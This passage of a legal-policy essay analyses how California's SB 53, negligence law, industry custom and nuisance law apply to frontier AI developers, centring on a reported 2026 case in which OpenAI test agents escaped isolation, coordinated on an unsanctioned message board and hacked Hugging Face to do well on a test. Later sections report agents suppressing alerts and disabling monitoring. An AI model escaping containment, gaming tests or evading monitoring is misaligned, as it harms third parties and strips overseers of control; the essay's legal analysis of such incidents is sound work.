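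Strict promises may also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but a heavy penalty for breaking such a promise would increase it.

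This objection is weaker if the developer benefited from the promise. Pellworth may have used its two-week test to win customers or to persuade legislators that stricter laws were unnecessary. If so, it can't fairly complain when a regulator expects it to keep the promise or say publicly that it hasn't.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company's promise about the future is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or leaves it on its website after deciding not to keep it. Breaking the promise later doesn't by itself make it false. Deception is easiest to prove when the company claims to have kept a promise that it broke.

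American regulators have long brought such cases over privacy and security. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants in a conversation read it, while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. The commission did not have to prove that anyone had eavesdropped. Zoom settled without paying a fine and agreed to run a security programme.

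Under the Unfair Competition Law, California's attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but the total can be much more than SB 53's $1 million if a court counts each copy of a misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

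Vague statements are harder to challenge in court. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors sued after the company's chief executive broke the ethics code he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because codes of conduct are aspirational and don't guarantee compliance. Pellworth could make the same argument about a general commitment to safety, but the argument is much weaker for a specific test in a framework that the law requires Pellworth to follow.

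SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how hard this rule could be to apply. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A regulator could argue that few people would read that far. OpenAI could reply that it disclosed the problem and its interpretation in the same document, which is good evidence that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

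### Three clauses in Pellworth's framework

Suppose the biology clause says, "Outside biologists will test each new model for at least 14 days before release." The regulator can prove a breach of SB 53 from the test log and the release date. If Pellworth admits in its launch report that the biologists had only four days, the admission would probably defeat a claim that the report was deceptive, but would not excuse the breach.

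Suppose the clause says only that Pellworth "will apply appropriate safeguards". OpenAI similarly promises "appropriate safety mitigations" in its framework. If the court decides what is appropriate, the attorney general will need experts to explain which safeguards a reasonable developer would have used, much as under a duty of care. If the court leaves that decision to Pellworth, Pellworth has promised very little, though it could still be in breach if it never made the decision.

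A regulator may do better to look for a more precise promise elsewhere in the same framework. OpenAI, for example, also promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. A regulator can check whether that document exists and was written before the launch. If Pellworth had made the same promise but had no such document, the attorney general could prove a breach without proving that any safeguard was inappropriate. A vague clause is also unlikely to make Pellworth's statements deceptive unless the company had no safeguards or knew they didn't work.

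In the third version, Pellworth changes "at least 14 days" to "a suitable period" in its framework on Wednesday, then releases the model on Thursday after four days of testing. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, and requires it to publish a material change and a justification "within 30 days". The Act does not expressly require notice before the change takes effect. Pellworth could argue that it complied with the framework in force on Thursday and had 30 days to publish the change.

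The attorney general could argue that a framework is not in force until the developer publishes it, because the Act requires the developer to publish and follow the same document. That reading fits the Act's purpose, but the 30-day rule makes it uncertain. A safer argument would focus on how Pellworth made the change. Every framework must describe how the developer updates it, and a developer that ignores its own procedure is in breach. OpenAI, for instance, promises to present material updates to a committee of its foundation's board. If Pellworth had made a similar promise and its head of product had simply edited the page on Wednesday evening, the attorney general would have a good case.

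The rewrite would not help Pellworth much with the other two legal theories. The old clause would still be evidence of what the company thought was necessary a day earlier. If customers could still read that clause on the website after the launch, Pellworth might be misleading them. And if Pellworth published a scientific justification for the change when its emails showed the real reason was a competitor's launch, it would be making a false statement about how it manages risk.

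A legislature could prevent most last-minute rewrites by requiring a company to publish any change that weakens its framework, say, 30 days before the change takes effect. Changes that strengthen the framework could take effect at once. The company might still need an exception for a test that turned out to be faulty, but it could publish its reasons before the launch.

### Complying with a poor framework

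These cases all depend on the developer having made a promise worth enforcing. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher says the compliance document defines tiers of risk but sets no binding safeguards for them, while the more detailed policy is voluntary.

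The voluntary policy may still have legal effects. A regulator could argue that Anthropic's policy fits SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it. Anthropic would reply that the Act's penalty for breaching a framework applies only to the one a developer publishes to comply with the Act. Even if Anthropic won that argument, the policy could be evidence in a negligence case, and falsely claiming to have followed it could violate the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

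One remedy for weak frameworks is to require minimum content. SB 53 already lists ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but mostly requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. Ziosi and colleagues include how much detail to require among the choices California still faces in implementing the Act. The state could require developers to name each test, the result that would trigger a safeguard, and the person who can approve an exception. That would make violations easier to prove, but a developer could still choose an easy test or set the trigger too high.

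California may set some AI safety standards itself. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The report's recommendations are not yet law.

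Outside audits, such as those Illinois will require, don't make a weak framework stronger. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was easy to satisfy. Gallagher prefers the model of financial auditing, in which companies don't write the accounting standards that auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield, an adviser on California's report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop ways to achieve them.

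Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is a strength because the technology changes too fast. AEI gives much the same reason for starting with transparency. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in an analysis of an OpenAI policy proposal that the evaluation methods and certified assessors needed to check compliance do not yet exist and will take years to develop.

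Ball's argument is strong against a statute that fixes a particular biology test for the next ten years, but weaker against requirements to keep test logs or give notice before weakening a framework, since those don't depend on the latest science. For the tests themselves, a legislature could require developers to keep up with the best available methods. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR (2025), does this by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". That standard will go out of date more slowly than a named test, but a regulator would need experts to prove that a developer had fallen short of it.

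A baseline set by the state would also reduce the risk of punishing developers for making ambitious promises. If the law required at least seven days of biology testing, a developer that promised 14 and completed 12 could owe a small penalty, or none if it disclosed the shortfall before launch. A developer that completed only four would be in breach whatever it had promised.

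## Does following industry custom show reasonable care?

A developer whose framework promises little can still be compared with its competitors. Courts often look at industry custom, the precautions that companies in a trade usually take. If Pellworth gave its biologists four days and every other frontier developer gave theirs two weeks, a judge would want to know why. If every developer gave four days, Pellworth would argue that nobody could have expected more.

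American and English courts both treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but neither treats it as conclusive. English courts give more protection to an employer that follows custom.

### The tugs without working radios

The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey after its crew was rescued.

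The weather bureau broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. The evening forecast, two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater, predicted "fresh to strong" winds. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board were private sets that didn't work. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of the milder morning forecast. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had received a report like the evening one.

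Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held tugs without them liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does.

Hand didn't need that last point to decide the case, because he found no custom either way. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he concluded that those who thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack". As a general rule, this reasoning would go too far, because one unusually cautious company could set the standard for everyone. The reasoning was fair here because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and tugs had no other way to learn of some dangers. A regulator citing the case against an AI developer would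 probably have to prove similar facts about the missing safeguard's cost, reliability and necessity.

Apart from the sunken barges, nearly all of this evidence would have existed even if the gale had missed them. An inspector could have found the broken radios, and the masters who took shelter could have explained why they valued the forecasts.

### Noise in the knitting factories

English judges deciding whether an employer took reasonable care usually start with *Stokes v GKN* (1968), brought by the widow of a tool setter who died of cancer after years of contact with oil at work. Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may follow "a recognised and general practice" that others have followed for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. The employer must keep reasonably up to date, and one that knows more than average about a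 risk may have to take more than the usual precautions. In a 1984 case about shipyard workers' deafness, Mr Justice Mustill added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for doing no more than the rest of its industry.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011) shows how much protection following industry custom can give. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where from 1971 to 1989 she was exposed to noise averaging about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day. The noise slightly damaged her hearing. A government code of practice published in 1972 had set a limit of 90 decibels. Sound energy doubles with every three decibels, so 90 decibels carries about three times as much energy as 85. The code included a warning that its limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk.

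The court held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. A 1986 European directive then required employers to make ear protectors available at 85 decibels, and a government consultation made its terms widely known in Britain. The court allowed employers about two more years to act. Average employers, including Mrs Baker's, were therefore not in breach before 1 January 1990, so her claim failed.

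Two better-informed companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had to act five years sooner, by the start of 1985. In 1983 Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer had strongly recommended ear protectors for workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. According to a Pretty Polly memo from December 1982, 20 years of exposure carried a 6% risk of hearing damage at 85 decibels and a 16% risk at 90.

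The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive for companies that took noise seriously to be worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance would have treated all the employers alike, and objected that the judge was blaming the two companies "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson replied that the two companies had themselves concluded that the 90-decibel limit was no longer acceptable, and that this was enough to make them liable. Lord Mance did not win a majority on this point.

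The two dissenting judges thought every employer should have acted by the late 1970s. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, they believed employers should have known of the danger by 1976 and could have reduced it at "not inordinate cost". So in their view, the majority had let the code excuse average employers for more than ten years.

A frontier developer is likely to be more like Pretty Polly than like an average employer, because it has its own safety researchers and test results. A two-year grace period would also make little sense for AI, since a developer may release several generations of models in that time. The employers in *Baker* needed time to set up a programme and instruct their workers, whereas Pellworth only had to let its biologists continue their work.

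*Baker* was a civil claim, but it also involved an older safety statute that used the words "reasonably practicable". The court held that general standards at the time helped to determine both what was safe and what was reasonably practicable. Veal explains that the Court of Appeal soon applied the reasoning in *Baker* on foreseeability to the 1974 Act. If judges also apply the reasoning in *Baker* on general standards, a developer prosecuted in Britain could cite industry practice in its defence.

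### Does frontier AI have a custom?

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, and their practices have had little time to settle. *Stokes* protects a general practice that has lasted for a substantial period, but no developer published a safety framework until September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, and the company has since replaced the last of them. A developer would struggle to show that a practice was established if the document describing it was three months old.

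Two comparisons give a better idea of what developers have in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examines what twelve companies say they will do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at what nine companies have disclosed about their conduct, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Practice | What twelve companies promised, according to METR | What nine companies disclosed, according to the Future of Life Institute |
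|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Nine say when or how often they will test | Four report tests on biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research; xAI omits AI research; the other four report almost nothing |
| Containment during testing | Eleven promise to protect models from theft, but containing an agent under test is not among the common elements | Very little |
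| Outside review | All twelve mention some kind of oversight, internal or external | Several use outside testers, but almost none has an independent review of its own tests |

The evidence of a custom is strongest for testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all test their leading models for the main catastrophic risks, and all four say they use versions that refuse less or have extra tools to find out what the models can do. A regulator could fairly say that a company training comparable models should do the same. It would be much harder to prove that two weeks of testing with outside biologists is customary, because developers choose different tests and testers. Anthropic, for instance, used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe Claude Opus 4.7. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helped people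 do dangerous tasks.

There is hardly any evidence of an industry custom for containing agents that try to get out of a test, which is a different problem from protecting models from thieves. Meta says it ran some sensitive tests on an isolated cluster of computers without external tools. But thorough testing often requires such tools. To find out the worst an agent can do, a tester may give it hacking software or access to the web. Better testing can therefore increase the need for containment, as became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

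Companies also use models internally before outsiders have finished checking them. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A regulator that penalised OpenAI for this admission, while its competitors disclosed nothing, would discourage disclosure.

Outside review is more common in policies than in practice. METR quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that promised a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed the main procedures, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had "no independent audit". OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay outside testers, which may make them less independent.

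A defence lawyer would question the index. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, so a company may have run a test that its published reports omit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers adapt their models and add their own safeguards. These are good reasons for a court to give the grades little weight, but a regulator could use a subpoena to check the underlying facts.

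### What each side can do with custom

A regulator can show that a precaution is feasible by pointing to competitors that already take it. This is especially useful under American workplace law, which makes the government prove feasibility. If three companies run a particular biology test before every release, Pellworth can't credibly say that the test is impossible or would ruin any company that ran it. Pellworth could still argue that its competitors are richer or that its own model is less dangerous. The regulator would also need other evidence that the test works, because the three companies could all be using an ineffective test.

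If nobody takes a precaution, a defendant will argue that a reasonable company would not have been expected to take it. OpenAI's reply to its critics, that every major lab faces the same problem, could support this argument. In America, *The T.J. Hooper* prevents the argument from settling the case. In England, *Stokes* strengthens it, but only if the practice is general and has lasted a substantial time "without mishap". After the Hugging Face attack, any developer that still contains its agents as OpenAI did in July 2026 will find it hard to show that the practice has been without mishap.

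An industry custom of not taking a precaution helps a defendant more than the lack of any custom. HSE won its case against Exolum even though the industry had no standard for such digs, because HSE could rely on the company's own policy and the managers' warnings. Where practices vary, a court has to weigh for itself the danger against the burden of the precaution.

Both sides will also argue about which companies to compare. Suppose Pellworth did not test whether its model could automate AI research. Only four of the nine companies in the index report such tests, so Pellworth would say that most of the industry doesn't run them either. The regulator would answer that Pellworth should be compared with the developers of the most capable models, since the risk depends on what a model can do. The regulator's approach is better, and SB 1047 would have taken it. But it leaves perhaps three or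 four companies, a very small sample for inferring what reasonable people do.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors take fewer precautions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the commitments conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer said Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what others do. Another criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for letting the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

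When OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025, it said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A developer that met those conditions would have a much better defence than one that quietly copied a careless competitor.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents fewer attacks once criminals can use a competitor's unprotected model instead. This argument applies only to misuse, and only if the two models give criminals similar help. It doesn't apply to containment, because a competitor's careless testing doesn't make another company's agents less likely to escape.

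The larger problem is that custom formed in this way is weak evidence of what is safe. Courts respect common practice because many companies weighing the same danger are unlikely to all be careless. That reasoning fails if the companies are copying one another. Suppose three developers each test for 14 days. One cuts its tests to ten days to launch first, and the others match it. Another later cuts to seven, and eventually all three test for four days. Pellworth could then prove that four days was customary, although no company had ever found that four days was enough.

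A court should give such a custom very little weight as a defence. Lord Dyson similarly warned in *Baker* that a written code may not protect an employer if heavy lobbying by interested parties has lowered its standards. A regulator might even use the clause against the developer, because internal records of the decision to relax a safeguard could show that the company had considered the safeguard necessary and affordable until a competitor did without it.

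In a case under SB 53, however, the clause could protect the developer, because a company that relaxes a safeguard when its framework allows it has not violated the framework.

### Written standards as a substitute

In a young industry, a written standard can partly take the place of custom. The noise code in *Baker* carried weight because an expert committee had prepared it, the government had published it, and it gave employers a clear number. Lord Dyson said that following an official code will often be a defence to negligence, but not if the code has fallen behind the science.

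The EU's Code of Practice is the nearest equivalent for frontier AI. Its signatories agree to set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and use state-of-the-art methods to draw out its capabilities. For their most capable models, they must also send the European Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. A signatory that stopped its biologists after four days would have to explain how it still met the standard for drawing out capabilities.

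Outside Europe, the code is more useful to a defendant than to a regulator. Its standards exceed best practice, so following it fully would be strong evidence of reasonable care, but a developer that fell short might still have done what the common law requires. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta publicly declined in 2025.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much weaker evidence. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks, but each company chooses most of what its framework contains. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). A regulator could use a signature to show that a company had accepted the need for a framework, but could not assume that all twenty signatories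 had followed one.

British law can give a written standard more force through codes of practice that HSE approves under the 1974 Act. If a prosecutor proves that an employer failed to follow a relevant provision of an approved code, section 17 requires the court to treat the breach as proved on that point unless the employer complied with the law in some other way. If an approved code required at least seven days of biology testing, HSE could rely on Pellworth's log, and Pellworth would have to show that its four days had been just as good. HSE has not approved such a code for frontier developers, and writing one would require agreement on testing methods, which the industry still lacks.

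## What do near misses and reported incidents prove?

When an industry has no settled custom or approved code, a regulator can still use past incidents as evidence. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused much less or none. Suppose that in January one of Pellworth's agents escapes from a test and posts a harmless message on a public website. The incident proves that Pellworth's agents can escape, which had previously only been predicted. It also puts the company on notice, so Pellworth can't claim in June that nobody had imagined an escape. If engineers trace the cause, the regulator may also learn which safeguard failed.

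The message doesn't prove that Pellworth took too little care, since careful companies have accidents too. It also doesn't prove that a catastrophe was likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

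METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. California alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 17,600 separate actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

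The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. On either account, the agents attacked another company to do well on a test, so a regulator would not have to show that an agent had a hostile goal before calling it dangerous.

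The attack did some harm, so this is not a pure pre-harm case. Xinhua reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets, but the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The company also had to investigate and contain the intrusion. The attack was a near miss only in comparison with something worse, such as the same 700 agents getting into the computers of a hospital or a power company.

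### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

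The main allegations would help to prove different things, and each would need more evidence behind it:

| Allegation | What it would help to prove | What the state would still need |
|---|---|---|
| In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources | OpenAI had a warning of this particular danger | Who saw the signs, and when |
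| OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for | It left out a precaution it had recognised, and its public assurances were misleading | Evidence that the monitoring would have caught the escape in time |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Its monitoring failed in practice | Evidence that a reasonable developer would have noticed sooner |
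| OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents | The danger recurs, and the public had an incomplete picture | What counts as losing control, and what OpenAI had led the public to believe |

The first allegation could be the most valuable, but accusing OpenAI of ignoring the signs is very different from accusing it of missing them. If an engineer saw the signs and carried on with the tests, the state has evidence like the 13.18 telephone call in *Exolum*. If nobody saw them, the state has to prove that OpenAI should have been watching more closely.

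The gap between 27 and 80 looks bad but isn't necessarily deceptive, since OpenAI may have published only the incidents it considered serious. The state's case would be much stronger if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were a complete list.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions that way. Either sum would probably matter less to OpenAI than an order restricting how it tests its models.

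According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions or goals. The argument about other labs could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because if every lab has identified the danger, OpenAI could have foreseen it. The argument is more useful for showing that OpenAI took enough care. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI could argue that it did what its competitors did and that nobody had a proven alternative. The state could answer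 that OpenAI could have postponed the test until it was able to contain the agents.

No court had ruled on the suit by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer was due in mid-December at the earliest. Bonta repeated in a newsletter on 22 November that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but he gave no new evidence for the claim.

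### What can 80 incidents prove?

This kind of catastrophe requires an agent to escape and the escape to cause enormous damage. More than 80 incidents are very good evidence that an agent can escape, but they provide much less evidence about whether an escape could cause enormous damage.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 80 were escapes and that each had the same small chance of turning into a catastrophe. Since none did, a statistician could be 95% confident that the chance was below about 3.7% per escape. But 80 escapes without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the chance were one in a thousand as if it were one in a million. Another 80 escapes would carry a 7.7% risk of at least one catastrophe in the first case and a risk of less than one in 10,000 in the second.

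The calculation also assumes that future escapes will be like past ones, which is doubtful because each generation of agents is more capable. A regulator would therefore need evidence about what the escaped agents could have done, such as their scores on hacking tests or a log of the systems they tried to enter.

A court would also want to know how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents in 800 tests would suggest that it could hardly control its agents, whereas 80 in eight million would be a much better record, though a single bad enough escape could still be a disaster. The incidents may also vary widely in severity, since "loss of control" could cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and a group of agents that attacked another company.

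British prosecutors would find the first step easier, because under *Chargot* they can use an accident as evidence of a risk, and they could use an intrusion the same way. They would still have to connect the intrusion to someone's health or safety, since section 3 of the 1974 Act does not protect datasets.

### Which other incidents count?

Courts are wary of evidence about other accidents because a jury might condemn a company for its history instead of deciding what it did this time. In California, a claimant using an earlier accident to prove that something was dangerous must normally show that the circumstances were substantially similar. If the claimant is only trying to prove that the defendant knew about the danger, the earlier accident need only be one that should have drawn the defendant's attention to the dangerous situation (*Laird v. T. W. Mather*, 1958).

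In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did, according to KQED. If OpenAI's staff knew about this before July, it could help prove they had been warned that capable models can escape. It would prove little about weaknesses in OpenAI's own testing environment. Unlike Mythos, OpenAI's agents had also not been asked to break out.

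OpenAI disclosed a more relevant incident of its own the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It had paused another unreleased model after that model escaped from isolation and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape would be excellent evidence of notice if managers knew of it before the attack began, but it could not show what they should have expected if they discovered it afterwards. The dates in OpenAI's incident log could therefore matter more than the details of either escape.

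Four nonprofit groups rely on a much wider range of incidents. On 12 November they asked a California court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

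The Australian incident resembles the Hugging Face attack because an agent allegedly entered a computer system without permission. The false police report may show that an agent exceeded its instructions, but it isn't good evidence that a company's test environment leaks. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also prove little about Google or Meta, unless those companies use similar models and safeguards. Unlike Bonta, the groups must also meet the Unfair Competition Law's requirement that private claimants have lost money or property, which can include resources that an organisation diverts to fight the problem.

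Incidents after July can help show that the danger has continued, which matters when a regulator seeks an order about future conduct, but they can't prove what OpenAI should have known in July.

### Changes made after the attack

According to Xinhua, OpenAI said in its 26 August report that it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access more tightly and adding monitoring. A prosecutor would ask why it hadn't taken these steps in June.

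California's counterpart to federal Rule 407 stops a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". The rule encourages repairs, but it also has a basis in fairness. The English judge Baron Bramwell expressed this in 1869 when he rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

The rule has several exceptions that would help California. If OpenAI claimed that better isolation had been impossible in July, the state could use the August changes to contradict it. OpenAI's September pause in training lasted six days, until 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. The state could not offer the pause as proof of earlier carelessness, but could use it to rebut a claim that pausing would have been unworkable.

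The exclusion may not cover every legal theory either. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a vehicle with an aluminium gearbox, California's Supreme Court let the jury hear that the manufacturer had later switched to stronger iron, because the claim was for a defective product and did not depend on negligence. Bonta could argue that his nuisance claim should be treated the same way, although OpenAI would say that he is still accusing it of culpable conduct.

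In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that Rule 407, which restricts evidence of repairs made after an accident, did not exclude a stress test done after a crash, because a test doesn't fix anything. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, but its reasoning would favour admitting OpenAI's technical report on what went wrong while excluding its list of improvements. Once OpenAI had learned how its agents escaped, any similar escape in October would be much harder to excuse.

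### When is a threat a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a whole community or a considerable number of people share. Blocked roads and polluted rivers are the traditional examples. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), California's Supreme Court said the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. Bonta must also show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance.

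A nuisance claim can cover harm that has not happened yet if the plaintiff is asking the court to remove a danger. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), an influential summary of American law, a court can award damages for a nuisance only after actual harm, but a threat of harm can be enough for an injunction. For example, an open mine shaft beside a footpath can be a nuisance before anyone falls in.

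*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is the closest precedent for what California wants. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste dump above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape. The court thought serious injury was highly probable, though it had not yet happened. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wanted a more flexible test that would require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm was more severe.

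Ryan's test would suit a catastrophic AI risk much better than the majority's. Under the majority's test, California might be able to prove that OpenAI's agents would probably attack somebody's computers again, since they have allegedly done so several times, but it would struggle to prove that they would probably cause a disaster. Bonta may therefore do better to base his case on repeated intrusions, which are serious enough to restrain, and use the possible disaster to justify a stricter order.

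OpenAI could cite *Koll-Irvine v. County of Orange* (1994), in which owners of a business park feared an explosion at an airport's fuel tanks. A California appeals court held that fear of a future injury could not support a claim for private nuisance. The state would distinguish the case on the grounds that it is suing on behalf of the public and that the agents have already escaped, whereas the tanks had never exploded.

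It is harder to identify the public right that OpenAI has interfered with. Breaking into Hugging Face wronged Hugging Face and its customers. To show that it was also a public nuisance, Bonta argues that any product or service that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk next time, and the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI can reply that companies already have to protect their computers from thousands of human hackers, so its tests add little to a danger everyone faces.

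Critics of nuisance law would add that such a broad theory lets judges regulate whole industries. Oklahoma's Supreme Court gave that reason, among others, when it threw out a nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. The objection has less force against OpenAI, because Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its pills after selling them, while OpenAI was running its agents on its own computers, in tests it designed and could stop. That makes OpenAI's position more like that of the company with the waste dump.

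Even if California proves a past nuisance, courts don't usually grant an injunction over conduct that is unlikely to recur. OpenAI's new safeguards will probably be its main defence on this point, and the state will have to show that they are inadequate. As evidence, Boone points to the complaint, which says that in early October, after the first round of improvements, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

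### Below California's reporting threshold

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The Act requires frontier developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that kills or injures someone, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

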